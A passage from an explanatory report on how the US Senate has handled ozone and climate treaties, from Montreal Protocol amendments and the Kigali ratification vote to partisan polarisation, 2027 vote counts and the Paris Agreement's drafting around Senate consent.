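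Congress can still limit that automatic effect. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol to end the use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in industrialised countries by 2005, apart from agreed exemptions. Congress then told the EPA to phase out the pesticide on the protocol's schedule, but no faster than the schedule in effect on 21 October 1998. If the parties later speed up the phase-out, international law will require the United States to move faster, but the EPA's instructions from Congress will stay the same.

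### Amendments: back to the Senate

An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so every time the parties have added a new family of chemicals or a new trade rule, the president has had to go back to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. The Senate has approved all five amendments.

| Amendment | Main additions | Senate consent | Time from adoption to consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform; the Multilateral Fund for developing countries | November 1991 | Nearly a year and a half |
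| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Methyl bromide, hydrobromofluorocarbons and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | November 1993 | About a year |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | October 2002 | Five years |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Bromochloromethane; more controls on HCFCs | October 2002 | Almost three years |
| Kigali, October 2016 | HFCs | September 2022 | Almost six years |

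Some of the delay in ratifying the amendments came from presidents rather than the Senate. George H. W. Bush took more than ten months to submit the London Amendment, and the Senate then approved it in six. The gap was wider for the Kigali Amendment, which Donald Trump never submitted during his first term. The Senate consented within a year of receiving it from Joe Biden.

Because the ozone treaty separates adjustments from amendments, diplomats can respond to new science on a listed chemical within months, but they need the Senate's consent to extend the treaty to a new industry. This unusual combination of speed and consent depends on the treaty having a list of chemicals. If a treaty regulated a vaguely defined activity, lawyers would have more room to dispute whether a change was a stricter schedule or a new obligation.

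### Decisions of the parties and American courts

The parties' annual meetings also produce decisions that are neither adjustments nor amendments. Some set the terms on which a country may use an exemption. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on whether the EPA must follow such decisions.

The case concerned methyl bromide, which farmers inject into the soil before planting. From 2005, industrialised countries could produce or import it only for uses that the parties had agreed were critical. In February 2003 the United States requested an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked over the requests that November and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004, where they allowed the United States 8,942 tons for 2005. Up to 7,659 tons could be new supply, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

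They also specified that governments should allow new production only when stocks could not meet the need and users had already taken every technically and economically feasible step to use less.

The EPA then authorised the full 7,659 tons of new supply. It let farmers without a critical use draw on the stocks and did not disclose their size. The evidence suggested they were at least as large as the whole exemption for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert predicted that the new production would lead to more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

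The EPA won *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, he reasoned, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Both possibilities raised serious constitutional problems, which he avoided by reading the treaty as creating an "ongoing international political commitment".

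Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to save fuel. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he wrote, nobody would think American law had changed. He also noted that the other parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule but had not used the protocol's procedure for violations.

The ruling did not affect adjustments, which the Clean Air Act expressly includes in its definition of the protocol. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. But a future litigant could argue that Randolph's constitutional concern extends to adjustments, since they also change American duties without a new Senate vote. The passage on the Constitution would be weaker support for that argument than it seems, because the court did not have to settle the constitutional question to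 decide the case. A case note published by Cambridge University Press, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), classes the passage as dicta, remarks that later courts need not follow.

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress how narrow it was. The protocol did not address the conditions on critical uses, so the parties' decisions did not interpret any of its words. He would not rule out that an international tribunal's judgment might bind the United States if the country had promised by treaty to obey it. The EPA had also stayed within the agreed tonnage, so the judges did not have to consider a case in which a government exceeded it.

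International lawyers were less sure that the decisions of international organisations are only political commitments, a question raised in the full title of the international law blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006). A decision that no American court will enforce could still bind the United States in its dealings with other countries.

If the Senate approves a treaty that leaves important conditions to later meetings, domestic groups may be unable to make the government follow those conditions. Drafters who want them to be enforceable need to put them in the treaty itself, or Congress has to write them into a statute.

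### Kigali: a domestic law before the treaty

The Senate's vote on the Kigali Amendment is the closest modern parallel to its 1988 vote. HFCs had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they trap heat roughly a thousand times as effectively as carbon dioxide. The amendment, which the parties adopted in Rwanda in October 2016, requires industrialised countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036.

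Supporters could not get a vote during Trump's first term. A group of Republicans asked him to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Supporters turned to ordinary legislation instead. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, sponsored the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which authorized the EPA to cut HFCs by 85 percent over about fifteen years. Congress passed it in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill, and Trump signed it.

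The act copied the rules that the EPA already used for other chemicals under the protocol. Algya (2022), in *The Kigali Amendment*, observes that the act essentially imposed Kigali's obligations on the United States before the country joined. The EPA issued its main regulation under the act in September 2021, a year before the Senate vote.

In 1987 strict American rules had been only a threat, but when senators voted in 2022, American companies already had to cut HFCs, so rejecting the treaty would not have spared them any expense. The treaty offered a matching duty on foreign competitors and guaranteed access to their markets.

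Passing the law first also let opponents ask why the country needed a treaty when its own statute already served the same purpose. Supporters had to show that joining would bring further benefits, and they mainly cited jobs and exports.

### The business campaign

Their main evidence was a 2018 report by two industry groups, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. The Alliance is the renamed CFC alliance that had accepted limits in 1986. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment, Joining 137 Nations* (2022) summarised the report's forecast that by 2027, Kigali would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs, raise American exports by $5 billion and reduce imports by nearly $7 billion.

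The job figure is less than a quarter of the 150,000 that Carper used, though it covers only manufacturing. Groups that wanted the treaty commissioned the forecast and published it two years before the AIM Act, so it doesn't measure how much the treaty would add once the domestic law was in force. It did show senators that the affected manufacturers expected to gain, which no major industry had predicted for Kyoto.

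Trade restrictions gave the companies another argument. The protocol's members must eventually stop trading in HFCs with countries that have not joined Kigali. Inside Climate News, citing the two industry groups, reported that American producers would lose access to some markets after 2023. Algya gives the date as 2033, the date in the amendment, which was then eleven years away.

The US Chamber of Commerce wrote to senators in the week of the vote, urging a yes and saying it might count the vote in its annual scorecard of members' votes. A bad score could be awkward for a Republican. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had testified against the climate treaty in 1997, supported this treaty, as did the American Chemistry Council. Appliance makers and chemical companies had spent billions of dollars on replacements for HFCs and wanted customers for them. Environmental groups such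 as the NRDC lobbied on the same side, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs* called the combination an "unusual coalition".

Business support probably mattered more than any general shift in views on climate. In August 2022, a month before the Kigali vote, the same Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate spending law in the country's history, with no Republican votes and Vice President Kamala Harris breaking a 50–50 tie. Algya attributes the difference to the two measures' expected effects on business. Republicans feared that the spending law would hurt the fossil fuel industry, while Kigali did not regulate fossil fuels.

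### The vote and the China condition

The Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the amendment in April 2022 and approved it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. On the floor, supporters first needed 60 votes to end debate, and they won 64–30. If the same 94 senators had voted the same way on the amendment itself, it would have passed with one vote more than the required two-thirds.

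The final vote, on 21 September, was more comfortable, with 69 in favour and 27 against (Congressional Record, 2022). All 48 Democrats and allied independents who were present voted yes, so supporters needed 16 Republicans to reach the two-thirds threshold of 64. They got 21, including Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader. In 1997 McConnell had wanted developing countries to meet the same limits as the United States, yet he voted for Kigali, which gave China about ten extra years. James Inhofe, who had already opposed a climate treaty in 1997, voted no.

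More Republicans opposed the treaty than supported it. If six of the 21 had switched sides, it would have failed.

Just before the final vote, the Senate changed the resolution of ratification to deal with China. Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah, both Republicans, proposed the change, and it passed 96–0. The finished text has three provisions besides the consent itself:

- A declaration that the amendment is not self-executing, which means that American courts cannot enforce it without a statute.
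- A declaration that China is not a developing country and that the United Nations and other intergovernmental organisations should not treat it as one.
- A condition requiring the secretary of state to propose, before the parties' 35th meeting, that they remove China from the protocol's list of developing countries.

The condition required the United States to make a proposal but did not require the other parties to accept it. Biden could satisfy the condition with a letter to the treaty's secretariat, so it posed almost no risk to ratification. Unlike in 1997, the Senate was willing to consent first and leave its complaint about China for later.

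Sullivan and Lee both voted against the Kigali Amendment, even after the Senate had adopted the text they sponsored. That text may have helped some of the 21 Republicans who voted for the treaty to defend their votes at home, but the roll call can't show that. Biden ratified the amendment shortly before the parties met in Montreal in the first week of November. According to the NRDC's *U.S. Joins Crucial Kigali Agreement Phasing Down HFCs*, the United States was by then meeting its obligations through the AIM Act.

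### The opponents' case

Ben Lieberman made the fullest case against Kigali in *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024), which he wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that had organised letters to senators in 2021 and 2022. He had earlier urged the Obama administration to follow the 1997 resolution.

He objected most to the treatment of China. The parties classed it as a developing country in the protocol's early years and never revised the decision, although it has since become the world's second-largest economy. Under Kigali, China can make and use cheap HFCs for about a decade longer than the United States, so its factories might undercut American ones that must buy costlier substitutes. It can also receive money from the Multilateral Fund, to which the United States has been the largest contributor. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming likewise argued that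 the treaty put American companies at a "competitive disadvantage" for ten more years.

The State Department disagreed. At the April hearing, Deputy Assistant Secretary John Thompson said that the longer schedule gave China no real advantage, because American-made substitutes would soon make HFCs obsolete. Lieberman replied that China would not fight so hard to keep a worthless status. His point about the classification is a good one in general, although China may value the status mainly because of other treaties, which involve more money and heavier duties.

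Lieberman also argued that business support was self-interested, because the large chemical companies that lobbied for the treaty held patents on the expensive replacements, and that consumers would pay for them through higher prices for air conditioners and repairs. The companies' own jobs forecast largely supports the claim of self-interest, since they expected to sell more. But the higher prices came from the AIM Act, which would have stayed in force if the Senate had rejected Kigali. A senator who wanted cheaper air conditioning had to repeal that act. The treaty makes repeal harder, because it would now put the United States in breach of an international obligation. This was probably the best reason for an opponent of the AIM Act to vote no.

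Events have so far supported Lieberman's view that making the request in the China condition would achieve little. The request reached the agenda of the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023, but China protested against even discussing it, and the parties made no reported progress. That December, Congress ordered the State Department to seek the same change in all treaties. Lieberman wanted Congress to go further and withhold money from the Multilateral Fund until China lost its status, as a bill by Barrasso proposed.

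### The United States in the ozone treaties in 2026

The United States is still a party to both the Montreal Protocol, which every country has joined, and the Kigali Amendment. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026) counts the United States among the 174 countries that had ratified the amendment by October 2026.

In 2025 Trump's second administration asked Congress to cancel $437 million for international organisations and programmes, which would have eliminated American funding for the protocol. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, reported that the United States had provided about a quarter of the Multilateral Fund's money since 1991. She thought withdrawal unlikely, partly because it could hurt American businesses. Kevin Fay, who heads the industry alliance, defended the international spending as a way to promote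 American technology and jobs. Developing countries that use the fund to replace old equipment often buy American products.

The administration has stayed in the ozone treaties while leaving other environmental bodies. In January 2026 it announced withdrawals from 66 international organisations, including the UNFCCC and the UN's panel of climate scientists, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The Senate had approved the UNFCCC unanimously as well, so a strong vote cannot by itself explain why the United States stayed in the ozone treaties. Companies also stood to lose sales if it left them.

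American delegates spent much of the protocol's working meeting in Bangkok in July 2026 disputing how much money the Multilateral Fund needed. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that it would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. The Americans complained that the panel was using "maximalist" scenarios, and Canada, Japan and the European Union joined them in asking for estimates based on actual consumption.

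The parties settled the matter in Kigali that November. The Ozone Secretariat reported a package of $695 million, with $360 million in new money and the rest unspent from earlier years. The previous package, agreed in 2023, was a record $965 million. The phase-down has started to show results. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties have met their first targets.

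## Finding the votes as the parties moved apart

Chuck Grassley of Iowa was in the Senate when it approved the UNFCCC without opposition in 1992. In January 2026, after Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the convention, Grassley said, "I think I would support the president." In *Senate Republicans shrug off Trump UN climate withdrawals*, Davidson (2026) reported similar reactions from other Republicans with some record of supporting climate or clean energy policy. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had no comment, and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, who chaired the environment committee, said she was "not surprised".

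Grassley, Murkowski and Capito had all voted for the Kigali Amendment in 2022. So a senator's party is a strong but imperfect guide to how he or she will treat a climate agreement, and a president looking for 67 votes has to know the exceptions.

### Measuring the split

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), which also campaigns for candidates, keeps the longest record of senators' environmental votes. It has scored every member of Congress since 1970. Representatives of about twenty environmental groups take part in the scoring, according to EBSCO. Each score is the percentage of the selected votes that the member cast on the environmental side.

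IFLScience's *Republican Senators Vote Against the Environment and Public Health* gives the Senate averages for 1970 and dates the main rift to after 1990. The later averages come from the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues* and Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*. For 2025, the League of Conservation Voters' *Ratifying Kigali Treaty to Cut Climate Superpollutants* lists an average for each state's two senators, and the table's last row uses those for the 25 states with two Republicans and the 22 with two Democrats or allied independents.

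| Year | Republican senators | Democratic senators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 29% | 44% | 15 points |
| 2016 | 14% | 96% | 82 points |
| 2017 | 1% | 93% | 92 points |
| 2025 | about 3% | about 96% | about 94 points |

In 2025 no state with two Republicans averaged more than 11 percent, and no state with two Democrats averaged less than 89 percent.

These scores exaggerate the split somewhat, partly because the groups have little reason to include votes on which everyone agrees. Some votes are on nominations to the executive branch and the courts (Bloomberg Government, *Conservation Group Rates Lawmakers Amid Energy Policy Debates*), and these votes follow party lines on almost any subject. The Hill's *Both parties see gains on environmental scorecard* reports that LCV has counted an absence as a vote against the environment. The list of votes also changes every year, so a fall of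 a few points may mean only that LCV picked harder votes. Cama's (2026) *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* reports that the 2025 edition rated lawmakers on 66 votes, including the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending law.

The scores are also a poor guide to votes on a particular treaty. The senators from Iowa, Louisiana and Mississippi averaged 0 percent in 2025, yet all six had voted for Kigali three years earlier.

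In opinion surveys, voters split too, but later. In 1997, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76 and 42 percent. The share of Republicans who said people are the main cause of warming fell from 53 percent in 2001 to 35 percent in 2015, then rose to 43 percent in 2016, according to Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic* (2016). Its figures come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), which concluded that the divide had grown since 2008. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called climate change a major threat.

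The size of the gap depends on the question asked, and the eight-point jump in a single year suggests that any one poll is weak evidence. People also change parties. If voters who worry about the climate leave the Republican Party, the average Republican becomes more sceptical even though nobody has changed their mind. And a poll about the causes of warming doesn't measure what voters would think of a senator who supported a treaty.

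Roll calls record how senators voted on an actual text. But the Senate has held few on climate limits, and party leaders decide which bills get a vote. A lopsided vote can also hide disagreement, as the 95–0 vote of 1997 did.

### Why the parties moved apart

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why the parties moved apart: companies and conservative groups organised against climate limits, party leaders told their voters what to think, the parties came to represent different states, and Republicans reacted against a cause they associated with Democrats.

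The best evidence on organised opposition concerns the climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill by comparing share prices with the odds of a climate law on a betting market. They then compared those estimates with each company's lobbying spending. Companies on both sides lobbied, but spending by the expected losers was more effective. Meng and Rode concluded in 2019 that lobbying had cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the estimate depends on a model of how lobbying works and leaves most of the bill's difficulties unexplained. Nor does it explain why the companies that stood to lose had so many more allies in one party than in the other.

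Riley Dunlap, the sociologist who led the 2016 study of the divide, puts more weight on party leaders. He told Inside Climate News, in *Fossil Fuel Money to GOP Grows, and So Does Climate Divide*, that Mitch McConnell sent his party a signal when he urged states to defy Barack Obama's rules for power plants. Republican voters then pressured any member of Congress inclined to act. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who supported a price on carbon, saw his donations dry up and lost to a Tea Party challenger in 2010. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2016) similarly describes voters' opinions as "vulnerable to manipulation by elites".

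Experiments support the idea that people follow their party. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues showed people climate policies and varied which party was said to have proposed them. Both Democrats and Republicans preferred a policy when it was attributed to their own party, whatever it contained. But such experiments measure first reactions to unfamiliar proposals, and by the 2010s most politically active people had firm views on climate.

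Geography explains some of the change in the Senate. In 2003 six Republicans voted for a cap on greenhouse gas emissions: John McCain of Arizona, Richard Lugar of Indiana, and four New Englanders, Lincoln Chafee, Susan Collins, Judd Gregg and Olympia Snowe. From January 2027 Democrats or an allied independent will hold all four New England seats. West Virginia had two Democratic senators in 1997, including Robert Byrd, and now has two Republicans.

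But geography cannot explain why senators elected by the same state vote so differently. Wisconsin's two senators averaged 49 percent in 2025, presumably because Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, scored near the top and Ron Johnson, a Republican, near the bottom. Geography also cannot explain Grassley's record, because he has represented Iowa throughout.

Capito's explanation was that the environmental movement had taken the UNFCCC "so far afield from the original intention". The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found some evidence of such a reaction. They compared news coverage of climate change with polls over several decades and found that Republican scepticism followed messages from Democratic politicians more closely than those from Republicans. Climate stories quoted Democrats more often in the early years, so many Republicans may have first come to know climate change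 as a Democratic issue. But prominent Democrats tend to talk most about climate when a bill is pending, which is also when its opponents spend most on advertising, so a comparison over time can't easily separate their effects.

The order of events slightly favours the explanations that start with politicians, donors and lobbies. Senators' scores began to separate sharply after 1990, while Republican and Democratic voters still gave nearly the same answers to Gallup in 1997, so Republican senators were probably not following voters who had already turned against climate policy. Since about 2010, voters seem to have maintained the split, because a Republican who favours climate limits can lose a primary.

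Of the four explanations, reaction against Democrats probably accounts least well for the Senate's votes. McCain promoted the 2003 emissions cap with Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, but only five other Republicans voted for it. Kigali came from a Democratic president and won 21 Republican votes. The companies that Kigali affected wanted it, whereas many of those that a general cap would have affected did not want one.

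### Was the two-thirds rule to blame?

Congress has considered binding limits on emissions as ordinary legislation, which needs fewer votes than a treaty. That record is a partial test of whether the Constitution kept the United States out of binding climate limits, and whether the country might have joined Kyoto or something like it if a treaty needed only a majority.

McCain and Joseph Lieberman, the Connecticut Democrat who had voted for the 1997 resolution, proposed the first such limits to reach a Senate vote. Their bill would have returned emissions from most of the economy to the 2000 level by 2010, a much easier target than Kyoto's, and let companies trade permits. Party leaders had agreed that the bill would need only a simple majority, but it lost 43–55 in October 2003, with about ten Democrats against it. The sponsors tried again in June 2005, adding support for nuclear power to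 attract Republicans. The same six Republicans voted yes, but several Democrats who disliked the nuclear provisions withdrew their support, and the proposal lost 38–60.

In June 2008 Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, got further with a bill whose cap would have required much deeper cuts by 2050. Supporters needed 60 votes to end debate and won 48, with 36 senators opposed. Six absent senators, including McCain and Obama, said they would have voted yes, which would have brought the total to 54. But ten Democrats from industrial and farm states, some of whom voted to end debate, wrote to their leaders that they could not support the bill in its final form. George W. Bush had also threatened a veto.

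| Proposal | Vote | Votes needed | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCain–Lieberman, 2003 | 43–55 | 50 | 7 |
| McCain–Lieberman, 2005 | 38–60 | 50 | 12 |
| Lieberman–Warner, 2008 | 48–36 | 60 to end debate | 12, or 6 with the absent supporters |
| House climate bill, 2009 | Passed the House 219–212; no Senate vote | 60 to end debate | Unknown |

The best chance came after the 2008 elections, when Democrats held the presidency, the House and for a time 60 seats in the Senate. In June 2009 the House passed a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey that would have cut emissions to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, worked on a version with Lieberman and John Kerry but withdrew in the spring of 2010. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up the effort that July because he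 did not have the votes. His party then held 59 seats, so he needed only one Republican if every Democrat agreed, but some Democrats did not.

On this evidence, the two-thirds rule did not by itself keep the United States out of binding limits. In 2003 and 2005, a cap milder than Kyoto failed to win the votes of half the Senate. Kyoto would probably have failed even under a majority rule. Even if the other 35 senators had all supported it, Bill Clinton would have needed 16 of the 1997 resolution's 65 sponsors to change sides to reach 51 votes.

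The two-thirds rule might have mattered between 2008 and 2010, when there was perhaps a bare majority for some kind of emissions cap. In a full Senate, a climate treaty with 54 supporters could have passed by majority vote but would have fallen 13 votes short of two-thirds. Even without the two-thirds rule, though, a treaty would have needed a domestic law to enforce its limits, and the 60-vote requirement for ending debate was enough to stop the domestic bills.

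Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 through a procedure that avoids the 60-vote step but is available only for taxes and spending. They could use it to pay companies to cut emissions, but not to cap emissions. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* points out that even in a polarised Congress, one party alone has enacted few major laws, and concludes that serious climate legislation may need "a crack in the wall of partisanship".

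### Treaties on other subjects

The Senate has been approving fewer treaties of every kind. It approved about 90 in the Congress of 2007–2008 but only nine in the next two Congresses combined. This drop makes the Senate look more hostile than it was. Many of the 90 must have already been waiting for approval, since George W. Bush sent far fewer than that in a typical two years. Obama sent even fewer than Bush. Many of the 90 were also routine agreements on taxes, extradition or legal assistance, which few senators had any reason to oppose.

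A low count can also reflect one senator's objections. The Senate usually approves routine treaties by unanimous consent, which any member can refuse. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up tax treaties for most of the 2010s because he thought they endangered the privacy of Americans' financial records. When the Republican leadership gave four of them floor time in July 2019, each received more than 90 votes. The treaties had had enough support throughout, but leaders had not wanted to spend several days debating them.

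Treaties with strong support in both parties still pass easily. In August 2022, seven weeks before the Kigali vote, the Senate voted 95–1 to approve Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO. Treaties run into trouble when one party associates them with the other party or with the United Nations.

New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons, was difficult to get through the Senate. It was approved on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed, with thirteen Republicans voting yes. Obama had the support of military leaders and of Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. He had also promised more than $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, money that doubtful Republicans wanted more than the treaty itself.

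Two years later the Senate rejected the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The vote on 4 December 2012 was 61–38 in favor, five short of the 66 required. This treaty had looked easier to approve than New START. It drew on American disability law, George W. Bush's administration had helped negotiate it, and Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled in the Second World War, came to the floor in a wheelchair to support it. Only eight Republicans voted yes. Opponents feared that a UN committee might use the treaty to interfere with home schooling and parents' decisions. Others objected to approving any treaty in the weeks between an election and the new Congress, although the Senate had approved New START in such a session.

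The disability convention cost American companies almost nothing and still failed, so business opposition can't be the only reason treaties lose Republican votes. Its supporters had little to offer doubtful senators. Obama could offer money for weapons in 2010, and Kigali's supporters could promise exports in 2022. In 2012 the main benefits would have gone to disabled people abroad and to Americans who travelled there, while senators who voted yes risked a primary challenge at home.

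### Counting to 67 in 2027

Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections, and their caucus will have 56 members when the new Senate meets in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so one backed by the whole caucus would need 11 Republicans. In 2022, when the caucus had 50 members, it would have needed 17.

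The obvious place to look for them is among the 21 Republicans who voted for Kigali, whose names are in the Congressional Record. Most have gone:

| What happened | Senators | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Left before the 2026 elections | Blunt, Burr, Graham, Portman, Romney, Rubio, Sasse | 7 |
| Retired or lost in 2026 | Cassidy, Collins, Ernst, Hyde-Smith, McConnell, Tillis | 6 |
| In the Senate from January 2027 | Boozman, Capito, Grassley, Kennedy, Moran, Murkowski, Wicker, Young | 8 |

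Graham had died, and his sister lost his seat to a Democrat (CBS News, *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026). Bill Cassidy lost his primary in May (CBS News, *Letlow, Fleming advance to runoff in Louisiana GOP Senate primary, defeating Cassidy*, 2026), but he had voted to convict Trump at his second impeachment trial, so we can learn little about Kigali from his defeat. In November, Collins lost to a Democrat (CBS News, *Troy Jackson wins Maine 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026), and Cindy Hyde-Smith lost in Mississippi (PBS News, *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi*, 2026). Capito won another term (Associated Press, *Republican Shelley Capito wins reelection to U.S. Senate from West Virginia*, 2026).

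Even if all eight remaining Republicans who voted for Kigali joined all 56 Democrats, the treaty would get 64 votes and fail by three. After their victory, Democrats need six fewer Republican votes than in 2022, but there are 13 fewer Republican senators who have voted for such a treaty. The two changes are connected because six of the nine seats Democrats gained (in Iowa, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio and South Carolina) were held in 2022 by Republicans who voted for Kigali.

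The three missing votes could come from the other 36 Republicans, some of whom voted no in 2022 and some of whom arrived later and have never voted on an environmental treaty. The treaty would also pass if four of its opponents missed the vote, because its 64 supporters would then be exactly two-thirds of the 96 senators present. Four senators missed the Kigali vote, although two of them were Democrats.

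This count is generous for most climate treaties, because Kigali had manufacturers' support and a domestic law already in force, and a treaty limiting carbon dioxide would have neither. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat in the House, was nonetheless "cautiously optimistic" the day after the elections, citing Republicans' past support for emissions trading and for protecting the ozone layer, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). But he was talking about domestic policy, where Trump can still veto bills.

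Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, and Trump is unlikely to submit a climate treaty before his term ends in January 2029. By then the count will have changed again. Of the eight remaining Kigali Republicans, all but Capito and Wicker hold seats up for election in November 2028, and Grassley will be 95.

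## Joining without a Senate vote: the Paris Agreement

Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 on his own authority, without seeking the Senate's consent, which would have required 67 votes. He could do so because the negotiators had left out nearly everything that most lawyers thought would require a Senate vote. They knew what to leave out largely because of assurances that senators had obtained in 1992, when they approved the UNFCCC.

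### The assurances of 1992

George H. W. Bush submitted the UNFCCC on 8 September 1992, and the Senate consented within a month. The United States became the first industrialised country to ratify it, as Bush noted in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* (1992).

The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention without a roll call. According to the debate record, the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), senators stood to be counted, and the presiding officer announced a two-thirds majority without giving a total. Nobody spoke against the treaty, but its supporters wanted opposite things from it. Republicans such as Trent Lott praised it for setting no binding limits on emissions. Al Gore, then a senator, complained that it was "completely devoid of any legally binding commitments to action" but thought later policy could build on it. Joe Biden said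 it was close to "pledge and review", in which countries announce their own plans and then examine one another's progress, and added that critics had widely judged this approach inadequate. Negotiators used much the same approach in Paris, when Biden was vice president.

Mitch McConnell worried that a future president might read binding limits into the treaty without asking the Senate. He supported it after Claiborne Pell, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, publicly assured him that the Senate would vote on any such change. Pell wanted to start negotiating binding limits at once.

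The committee had also asked the Bush administration what it would do with later agreements. Officials said they expected to submit protocols to the Senate, but that how they treated each one "would depend on its subject matter". They were firmer about a protocol with "targets and timetables" (numerical emission limits with dates), writing that they "would expect such a protocol to be submitted to the Senate".

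The committee used stronger language in its own report, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010) quotes. If the parties to the convention decided "to adopt targets and timetables", the committee wrote, the decision "would have to be submitted to the Senate for its advice and consent" before a president could ratify it. The committee added that if the executive branch reinterpreted the convention "to apply legally binding targets and timetables" to the United States, this would alter the "shared understanding" between the Senate and the executive branch and would also need the Senate's consent.

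The words "legally binding" appear in the sentence about reinterpretation but not in the one about new decisions. This difference hardly mattered in 1992, when the argument was about binding limits, but it was central to the dispute by 2015.

The Senate could have made this understanding a condition of its consent, but the resolution of ratification contains no conditions. The law professor Daniel Bodansky concluded in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* (2015) that the 1992 statements do not bind a president, although a president should take them into account. The Congressional Research Service gave them more weight. It thought a court would probably find it unconstitutional for an agency to use the UNFCCC as authority to impose numerical limits on industry, because the Senate had consented on a different understanding.

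### Drafting around the Senate

The Obama administration already had a model in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a nonbinding commitment under which each industrialised country named its own target. The United States pledged to cut emissions to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020, and Obama did not submit the accord to the Senate. Over the next five years, American diplomats won broad support for this approach, including from China, according to *Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, an article on how far the United States shaped the outcome.

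Another nonbinding accord like Copenhagen's would not have been enough, however, because governments had agreed in 2011 to negotiate an outcome "with legal force" that applied to all parties. The American negotiators therefore needed a text that was binding in some places but not in others. In May 2015, seven months before the Paris conference, Bodansky examined which of the possible provisions a president could accept alone.

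| Possible content | Could the president accept it alone? (Bodansky) | What the Paris Agreement contains |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to achieve a national emission target | Doubtful, because US law had no emissions cap | No such duty |
| A duty to carry out the target through domestic law | Doubtful, because the US target was not in US law | A duty to pursue measures aimed at the target |
| Duties to submit a target, report on progress and accept review | Yes, on strong grounds | Binding duties |
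| New binding payments to developing countries | Arguably not | A general duty carried over from the UNFCCC, with no amount |
| A right to withdraw | Yes, and it would strengthen the president's authority | Included |

The duty to pursue domestic measures comes closest to what Bodansky thought would need approval. But the UNFCCC already required countries to draw up and carry out programmes of measures against climate change, so the administration could treat this duty as a restatement of an existing one.

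Each country submits its own emission target, called a "nationally determined contribution", which is not part of the agreement itself, and must submit a new one every five years. In March 2015 the United States had announced a target of cutting emissions 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. The agreement obliged the country to have a target and report on it, but not to meet it.

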